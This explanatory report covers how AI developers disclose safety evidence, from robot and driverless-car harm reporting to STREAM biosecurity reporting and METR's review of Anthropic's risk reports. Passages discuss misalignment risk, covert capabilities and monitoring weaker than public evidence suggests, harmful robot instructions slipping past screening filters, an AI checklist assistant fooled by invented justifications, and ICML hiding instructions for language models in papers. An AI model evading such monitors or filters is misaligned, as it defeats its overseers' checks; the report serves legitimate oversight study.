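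## What is reported about physical harm from robots and automated vehicles?

California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, but robots and cars usually hurt people one at a time. Harm from embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) should be easier to report than harm from a chatbot, because anyone can count collisions and broken bones. Companies that run driverless cars on American roads have had to report their crashes since 2021. Researchers who teach robots chores such as tidying kitchens have no such duty, and they mostly report how often the robot succeeds.

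### How a model moves a robot

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of these models. An image encoder converts the images into numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf". An action decoder then produces motor commands, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left and closing it. After the robot moves, the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats.

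Developers train these models mostly by imitation. People steer robots through many tasks, and the model learns to predict the robots' movements. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) used 970,000 such demonstrations. A model trained this way learns to keep a phone off a hot stove only to the extent that the demonstrators did so.

Li and colleagues argue that safety is harder for robots than for chatbots because no content filter can undo an injury, small errors build up over a long series of movements, and a safety check that takes half a second may come too late. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt can also break something or leave the robot unable to continue its plan.

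### What robot developers report

Research papers on these models concentrate on success rates. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that a wheeled robot with two arms cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time in homes that were not in its training data. The paper also discloses that simple controllers carry out the model's commands without separate collision detection. It mentions this to show how little engineering the system needs, but this is also one of the most useful safety facts in the paper, because anyone thinking of using the robot near a toddler would want to know it.

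Success rates reveal little about harm. If a robot fails to load a plate into the dishwasher, the trial counts as a failure whether the robot left the plate on the counter or threw it across the room. A trial may also count as a success even if the robot knocked over a lamp on its way to the sink.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan et al., 2025) sorts the robot's failures by cause. The system failed on 22% of sub-tasks: 9% because of a bad plan, 4% because it misjudged when a step was finished, and 9% because the movement went wrong. The comparison system, which used a general-purpose model as its planner, failed on 44.5%. This breakdown helps engineers fix the robot, but a safety inspector would also need to know how many of the failures could have hurt someone.

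Google DeepMind discusses physical safety in several documents about its Gemini Robotics models, including the Gemini Robotics 1.5 report and three documents from July 2026. Those three are the announcement by Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, and the model cards for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which plans a robot's tasks, and *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which controls a robot's movements. Four documents from one company can't represent the field. The information they give on six basic questions is below.

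| Question | 1.5 report, safety section | Robotics 2 announcement | ER 2 card | On-Device 2 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force or speed limits | Tests whether the model obeys weight limits | No figures | No figures | Advises users to add force control |
| Emergency stop | Safety systems "when needed" | Model can order a stop if someone comes too close | Not mentioned | Advises users to add hardware safeguards |
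| Tests near people | Questions about injuries in text and video | Test of detecting people nearby, no figures | Gains in monitoring human safety, no figures | Not mentioned |
| Failures | 22% of sub-tasks, in another section | No figures | Refers to another page | Success rates, but no collision rates |
| Refusing dangerous instructions | Adversarial tests | New test of refusing unsafe commands, no figures | Refers to another report | Not mentioned |
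| Incidents | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Parada refers readers to a separate safety report for details, so some of the missing figures may be there, but customers are supposed to consult the model cards. Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 card gives precise success rates, such as a rise from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot with more training data. The company also tracked collision rates on some robots, but the card doesn't give them.

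The same card clearly excludes the risks of robots that walk or roll around, because Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on standing robots with two arms. Readers can use this limit to rule out a purchase. In the ER 2 card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury, as in health care or transport. This resembles the NeurIPS statements that left caution to practitioners, although a contract makes this instruction binding.

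*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. Hansen and Xu don't state in the text how many times they tried this, but they do report that the model was 57.4% accurate at judging how far a task had progressed.

Tests on physical robots can also leave out the most dangerous systems. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer for robots that general-purpose AI models control. The researchers tested it in 3,312 simulated runs and 143 runs on a real arm. To protect the operators, they excluded one model, GPT-6 Luna, from the real-arm runs because it had moved the arm unpredictably in early trials. That was the right decision, but it means the physical results cover only models that seemed safe enough to test. The researchers explained the exclusion. If they had only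 listed the models they tested, the physical results would have looked more reassuring than they should.

The main robotics conferences require little information about physical harm. The engineering association IEEE, which sponsors two of the largest, requires authors who experiment on people to state whether an ethics board approved the study. The Conference on Robot Learning has asked authors to discuss their limitations. Authors can satisfy both rules without reporting how often their robot struck anything. The research agenda *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) includes safety among its challenges but gives it a single paragraph.

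### What tests of dangerous instructions measure

The simplest safety test is to ask a robot to do something harmful. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four unsafe instructions to six general-purpose language models controlling robots. Four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Setting up the test and running it on a first model took less than two days, so the time required is not a good reason to leave refusals out of a report.

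Vision-language-action models are harder to test because many of them produce only movements and can't refuse in words. If a robot controlled by one of these models fails to put a phone on a hot stove, it may have recognised the danger or just dropped the phone.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using pairs of simulated scenes. Both scenes in a pair require the same movement, but only one is dangerous. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a stove in the second. A robot that does both has the skill to make the movement but lacks the judgement to avoid the danger.

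Chen's team also recorded how far the robot got. An attempt begins when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. The robot commits when it reaches a position from which the harm is nearly irreversible, and it succeeds when the simulator registers the task as complete. A robot that carries a bottle to a laptop and starts to tip it, then drops it, has committed without succeeding, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have scored it as safe.

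The researchers trained four models on safe demonstrations alone and compared early and final versions. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. For example, an early version of one model, π0, completed neither the safe nor the dangerous task in a pair that involved pouring. The final version completed the safe task in 24% of trials and the dangerous one, pouring liquid onto electronics, in 18%. A paper that reported only the safe-task result would leave out the increase in dangerous behavior.

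The result is not very surprising, since nobody had shown these models when to stop. Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. They used a second AI model that watched the scene and could block the robot, but it also missed some dangers. They also added to the training data an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot backs away from a dangerous task. Models trained this way relied on superficial cues and mixed up safe and dangerous scenes that looked or sounded alike.

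In *HazardArena* the danger comes from the objects, so the test doesn't cover ordinary acts done for a malicious purpose. Karne and Balaji (2026) tested such acts in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They took five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason that was either harmless or harmful, such as making a dog sick. They worded each harmful reason in three ways, from implied to bluntly stated.

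The reason made almost no difference to π0.5. It completed 97.1% of tasks with a harmless reason and between 95.4% and 96.6% with a harmful one, over 175 runs for each wording. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 19 of 20 runs without an extra sentence but failed all 560 runs with one, including those with a harmless reason. Had Karne and Balaji left out the harmless reasons, they could have reported this general failure as a perfect safety score.

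They also tested three programs that screen written instructions for danger. The programs caught 92% to 98% of the blunt requests. When the harm was only implied, two caught none and the third caught 6%, whereas human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82%. Stricter settings helped, but the programs generally had to block about one harmless instruction in ten to stop most of the implied requests.

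The study covers one simulated kitchen and 51 harmful reasons, all written by an AI model. Any such filter is also limited, because someone who wants to poison a dog can tell the robot to put the cheese in the bowl without saying why. Better screening would mostly help when the purpose comes up anyway, for instance in an earlier conversation with the robot.

Some robots use a language model to plan a task before a second system carries it out, and the plan can be dangerous even when the request is innocent. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of an instruction to put down a knife because a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table fulfils the instruction, but putting it in a drawer keeps it away from the child. They wrote 12,279 planning tasks with hidden dangers and judged the plans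 by fixed logical rules, so another team should get the same verdict on the same plan.

On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, the best planner of the 23 models failed to find a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to the product of two numbers:

safe completion ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

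Between a small Llama model and one more than a hundred times larger, planning ability rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while safety awareness rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.2% safe completions for the small model and 27% for the large one. The large model also completed about 25% of the tasks dangerously, compared with about 0.3% for the small one. A developer who reported only the safe completions could advertise a huge gain in safety, so a report needs to give the dangerous completions too. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

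### What machinery standards would require

International standards for factory robots require engineers to assess the hazards of the whole installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby. Replacing a robot arm's sponge with a knife may therefore make an acceptable installation unacceptable.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, limits the force and pressure a robot may apply to different parts of the body. The limit for pressing against a face is 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.5-kilogram object. Reichwein notes in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (2026) that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of this specification in 2025. A robot report could easily include measurements of contact force or pressure, and a laboratory with the same robot and a suitable sensor could repeat them.

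Standards also cover how reliably a safety function must work. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) names two that grade this reliability, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. A common ISO 13849-1 grade for robot safety functions allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or about 114 years of continuous running.

AI tests fall far short of this level of proof. If a model stops the robot in 99% of trials when somebody approaches, and people approach it 50 times a day, it will fail to stop about every other day. To show by testing alone that the failure rate is below one per million hours, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million hours without a failure. Engineers avoid such long tests by calculating reliability from the known failure rates of simple parts and by duplicating the important ones.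 This doesn't work for a neural network, because its mistakes don't come from worn-out parts. A manufacturer can instead leave the emergency stop to separate hardware, such as a laser scanner that cuts the power when someone crosses a line.

Parada correctly describes stopping for people as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with humans, but the standards also require the stop to be reliable. Google DeepMind states in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, its page about the earlier 1.5 models, that their ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This disclosure is more useful to a factory manager than a high benchmark score, because it means the factory still needs another way to stop the robot.

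*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, makes a related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic, the safety test that Google DeepMind introduced with Gemini Robotics 2. The test examines how a model behaves but doesn't certify a complete robot or establish what the robot may do at a particular site. According to *ARC*, every leading model broke at least 30% of the physical limits in an earlier version of the test. *ARC* promotes its own certification scheme, but its distinction between testing a model and approving a machine is sound.

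A manufacturer shows its certification paperwork to customers and inspectors, but a standard doesn't require it to publish how many people its robots have injured.

### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or vehicles with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day after learning of a serious crash to report it.

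NHTSA has amended the order several times. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed away, and the reporting threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles is now $1,000 in property damage. These changes reduce paperwork, but they could also explain any fall in reported crashes after June 2025.

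The first figures, published in June 2022, are easy to misread. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems in about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But Tesla had a very large number of cars with such a system on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. For these reasons, NHTSA warned against comparing companies. It also did not collect data on how many miles each system had driven.

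Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. Tesla has used this option to withhold its descriptions of what happened, so the public may learn that a Tesla hit something but not what maneuver the car was making.

### Why California's takeover reports misled

California has required companies that test automated vehicles there with a human at the wheel to report each year how far they drove and how often the driver took over, or the system switched itself off, because of a failure or a safety concern. Journalists used these reports to rank companies by miles driven per takeover.

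The tables were a poor guide to safety, partly because companies chose which takeovers to include. Apple's figures for 2018 are an extreme example. Its cars recorded 69,510 takeovers in 79,745 miles, or about one per mile. In the middle of that year, Apple began counting "important" takeovers separately. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one per 2,000 miles, an apparent improvement that came mostly from the narrower definition.

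Takeover counts also depend on the roads, so a company that tests on quiet suburban streets can report fewer than a rival that tests in central San Francisco. Worse, a company that wants a good figure has a reason to tell its drivers to wait, because taking over early adds to the count even when it may prevent a crash.

California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, even though its takeover rate for 2022 had made it look more than five times as safe as its competitor Waymo. Cruise had reported one takeover per roughly 96,000 miles, and Waymo had reported one per roughly 17,000.

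### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had meant for officials to learn what happened from the video itself. Internet problems probably interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, though more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The company's statements to journalists described how the human driver had hit the woman first and how the Cruise car had braked, but omitted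 the dragging. Its crash report to NHTSA omitted the dragging too.

The Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA for its incomplete reports, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to the state agency that licenses taxi services. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business that December.

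The fines were trivial for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits was much more serious. California's AI safety law allows penalties of a similar size for false statements, but it doesn't require developers to hold a permit that the state could revoke.

Cruise's case also shows that a company can file a required form on time and still omit the most important fact. Regulators discovered the omission because there was a video and they had the power to demand it. If a robot injured someone in a private laboratory, there might be no record outside the company.

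### Waymo's crashes per mile

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes the number of miles its cars have driven without a human driver and a list of crashes that readers can match to its NHTSA reports. In a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They calculated the human rates from police crash records and estimates of total traffic, and adjusted them for where Waymo's cars drive.

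According to the study, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. These differences are large enough that small errors in the human rates would not erase them.

Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raised the human crash rates using a government estimate of how many injury crashes go unreported. If that estimate is too high, Waymo looks better than it should. The human rates also include crashes involving drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. This is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car.

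An analysis by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoids some of these problems by using liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Based on Swiss Re's data, human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, or 90% fewer when the comparison was limited to recent car models. Because two claims is a small number, the true reduction could be as low as about 72%.

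Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion over distances such as 56.7 million miles, a point made repeatedly by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over that distance would be expected to cause fewer than one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

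Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. These violations put children in danger but would not have changed the number of injuries per million miles. Waymo recalled its software that December.

### Why outsiders can check a rate

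These criticisms are possible only because Waymo published figures. Koopman can object that Waymo has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths because the company disclosed its mileage. If Waymo left a serious crash off its list, a police report, an insurance claim or another driver could often expose the omission. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo, but California also collects it from driverless taxi services in the state, so a false total would mean misleading a regulator as well as the public.

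Parada's statement that "Safety is foundational to our robotics research" may well be sincere, but no accident could prove it false. A specific claim, such as two injuries in 10,000 hours of work near people, could be disproved if a third injured person came forward.

Robot developers could publish such a rate now. They would need to record the hours their robots spend within reach of people, each unintended contact and the force of the impact. Outsiders would find the rate harder to check than one for cars, because cars crash on public streets in front of witnesses. American employers must tell the federal workplace safety agency when a work accident puts someone in hospital, so some serious warehouse injuries would come to light. Injuries in private homes would be harder to verify because the injured person may be the only witness.

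## Which forms of disclosure can a reviewer check?

Hardly anyone outside an AI company has a record of how its model answered questions about viruses. Readers of a system card or a conference paper therefore depend on what the authors include much more than readers of research on car crashes do, because crashes leave police reports and insurance claims.

### Four tests

A reader who wants to know how far to trust a disclosure can ask four questions about it:

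1. Is the claim specific enough that it could turn out to be false?
2. Have the authors supplied the evidence for it?
3. Does the reader have the access and the time to examine that evidence?
4. Does a false claim cost the authors anything?

Suppose a developer writes that its filter blocks 98% of dangerous chemistry questions. The claim is specific, but a chemist can't judge whether the test questions resemble what a poisoner would ask unless the developer publishes them. Even then, she needs permission to attack the filter, and perhaps a week of free time. If she finds that the filter actually blocks 70%, the developer may only have to issue a correction.

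The main forms of disclosure usually do as follows on these tests, though some authors do much better:

| Form | Specific? | Evidence supplied? | Access and time? | Cost of a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | If the author chooses | Rarely | Quick to read, seldom possible to test | Almost none |
| Checklist answer | Yes, no or N/A, often with a section number | Only if the cited section answers the question | Minutes per answer, across many papers | Rejection for a missing form, rarely for a wrong answer |
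| Structured evaluation report | Yes, if complete | Methods and scores, but often not the questions | Experts can judge the method, but few can repeat the test | Criticism, and possible fines in California for false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Released code or data | Yes | Yes, for technical results | Anyone with the skill and the computers | A public failure to reproduce the result |
| Third-party assessment | Usually | Much to the assessor, less to the public | Days or weeks for the assessor, only a report for the public | Damage to the reputations of developer and assessor |

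A free-text statement can be specific, as OpenAI's was about GPT-3 and occupations, but reviewers seldom penalize vague ones. A checklist answer points to a section of the paper, which makes it look stricter, but a reviewer has to read that section to check the answer. Some EMNLP authors cited sections that covered only technical weaknesses.

Released code and data are the easiest disclosures to check, at least for claims about what a system can do. If a voice-cloning team publishes its model and test recordings, anyone with a suitable computer can measure how convincing the imitations are. But a reviewer can't tell from the files whether the speakers consented to the recordings. For the most dangerous systems, releasing the code and data may also cause the harm that mitigation is meant to prevent.

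Authors often omit details that would take one line to report, even for harmless tests. Evaluation Cards, a public tracker, collects more than 130,000 published scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. For 78% of these scores, the report omits at least one setting needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum length of the model's output.

### The STREAM standard

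A reporting standard is meant to prevent gaps in disclosure by listing what a developer should include. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting only the minimum. Several criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28.

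Three criteria concern the threat. Developers should explain which ability a test measures and what sort of attacker might use it. They should state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks this ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They should also print a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and state whether it is typical. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that registers in advance a threshold of 60%, the level of science undergraduates. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model can't give expert help with laboratory problems, while a higher one would only be a reason for more tests.

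Nine criteria cover how the developer built and marked the test. Three always apply: the number of questions, the format and scoring of the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked open-ended answers, the developer should also describe their qualifications, how they worked (for instance, whether they knew which answers came from a model) and how often they agreed. If an AI model marked the answers, the developer should identify it, describe its instructions and report whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. That comparison is useful because some AI graders have given higher marks to models from their own family.

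Three more criteria concern elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Developers should identify the version they tested and how it differs from the one they released. They should list the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them, because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. They should also describe the prompts, the tools and how much computing power they allowed.

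Under the three criteria for results, a paper should report the most informative scores (usually the average and the best), the uncertainty in those scores, the number of runs, and the results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards. The best score may matter more than the average because an attacker might need only one good answer.

Five criteria help readers interpret a score. A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows whether virologists got 40% or 90%. If human experts took the same test, the developer should report how many took it, how they were recruited, how well they did, and how much time, help and pay they received. If no experts took it, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison.

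The final five concern the decision. The developer should state:

- its conclusion about the risk and the evidence behind it
- which results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered them in advance
- how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as people find new ways to use it
- how long its staff had to consider the results before release
- any important disagreement or uncertainty about what the results meant

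These questions are concrete, so boilerplate doesn't answer them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, is less specific. It advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and protocols, but leaves them to decide how much detail is enough.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could score full marks for describing a badly designed test, or for describing excellent tests that show its model is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the developer's own report, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison reported only in the original benchmark paper. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from searching other documents.

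### A virology test in OpenAI's o3 report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, later used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these companies because their reports were among the most detailed at the time, and invited each company to dispute its grades.

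Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one of the three reports, and the other seven by none. The results for any single test were much worse. Even counting criteria met only in part, Google DeepMind met at most 5 of the 19 that applied, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23.

One test in the o3 report shows what such gaps can hide. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. These are the entries for some of the main criteria, based on the findings of Reed and colleagues:

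| Item | In OpenAI's report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Multiple choice, one option to select | Reported |
| Score | 59%, the same as the earlier model o1 | Reported |
| Human experts' score | Given | Reported |
| Confidence interval | No labelled interval | Missing |
| Sample question | None | Missing |
| Prompts, tools and other elicitation | No full description | Incomplete |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally | Withheld |

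SecureBio later tested o1 and o3 on virology in a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between good models and slightly better ones, so a reader who saw only those results would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

OpenAI's 59% figure was accurate, and the company couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after the report. But it could have warned readers that its own format might hide an improvement, just as it explained its changes to another biology test. Without that warning, readers needed access to the test and both models to discover the difference.

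Outside reviewers also have trouble telling whether information is "missing" or "withheld". Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in its report on Claude Opus 4, but printed no sample. It had good reasons to keep most of the questions secret, but printing one in redacted form would have let readers tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which are very different abilities.

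These reports are old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But one of the gaps they found remained in November 2026, when readers of the Claude Mythos 5.2 card couldn't tell which biology scores would have changed Anthropic's decision.

### Can software do the checking?

Reviewers have limited time to check disclosures. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and had 56 ethics reviewers. If ordinary reviewers had flagged 3% of the submissions, as at NeurIPS in 2021, and two ethics reviewers had read each flagged paper, each ethics reviewer would have had about 26 papers. Ordinary reviewers had to read the body of each paper but not the appendices, where authors often put the details of tests and safeguards. Reviewers can also miss serious errors in what they do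 read. The paper cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could do some of the checking at NeurIPS 2024. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and the assistant checked each one against the conference's checklist. In a follow-up survey, more than 70% of respondents found it useful, and 70% intended to revise their paper or their checklist answers. Some who resubmitted had made substantive changes in response to its comments. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52).

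Volunteers are probably more willing than other authors to act on advice. There was also no comparison group, and Goldberg and colleagues accept that they can't be sure the assistant caused the improvements, since authors revise their papers before a deadline anyway.

They also tried to fool the assistant, and got better verdicts by adding invented justifications to the checklist. Today's models interpret text much more accurately than those of 2024 and would make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help them detect invented justifications. If the voice-cloning team invents an access agreement, it can describe the agreement in flawless detail. To catch the lie, a program would have to search for the model online or ask to see the agreement.

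Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, built a more ambitious tool, which judges whether someone could repeat a study using only the paper's text. It maps the path from the data through the methods and experiments to the results. Then it gives the paper one score between 0 and 1 for how fully the authors describe each step, and another for how well the steps connect. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two:

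overall score = √(description × connection)

A paper that scores 0.9 for description and 0.4 for connection gets 0.6 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.65. The formula therefore makes it harder to compensate for a missing connection by adding detail to the description.

The tool reached 61% accuracy on three sets of papers with known answers. If it did equally well at ICML, it would misjudge about 9,600 submissions. That accuracy may be good enough to show a reviewer where to look, but it's far too low for rejecting papers. The tool measures only whether authors described their work completely, so it can't detect that a fully described experiment never took place.

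Software may be more useful for helping reviewers than replacing them. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, cited by Kim and colleagues, 27% of reviewers who received automated comments on their reviews revised those reviews, and the revised reviews were longer and more informative.

Any such scheme still needs a penalty for cheating, though penalties don't deter everyone. ICML forbade some of its 2026 reviewers to use language models. It hid instructions for language models in the papers to catch offenders, identified several hundred reviews that broke one of its policies, and rejected the offenders' own submissions. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban still admitted using a language model. The people who answered may not be typical, but authors may be no more honest when they fill in their checklists.

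### What METR learned inside Anthropic

An outside assessor with enough access can see what a developer left out of its published documents. METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 is the best recent example, partly because METR reported how much Anthropic had withheld.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It divided the argument into eight numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This makes it easier for critics to identify the claim they think is wrong.

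In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this argument in October using Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

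Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't check this conclusion.

METR had far more access for its next study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

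Readers can check part of the reasoning. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores shows progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A sceptic can use the lower figure to argue that METR overestimated the acceleration.

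The main conclusions are much harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets a redaction that affects one of the most important findings. METR had found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

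| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

Deeper access gave METR better evidence for its conclusions, but public readers could examine less of that evidence. This may be because knowing how to speed up AI research is so valuable to rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions except where METR noted it.

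Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and internal statements. In August, the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the internal version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

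The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed little catastrophic risk in July, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An outside review can also lead a developer to change its report. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes it described.

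Some failures might never become public if the developer didn't report them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations between contractors and its models. Outsiders testing the public product would have had little chance of noticing. Anthropic got a bad headline for admitting the failure, while a company that kept quiet about a similar one would probably have avoided bad press. Companies therefore have a reason to keep quiet unless doing so also becomes risky.

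### Who decides what the public may read

At present, the developer largely decides what a reviewer can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

Brundage's group proposes audits in which independent experts use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The group recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

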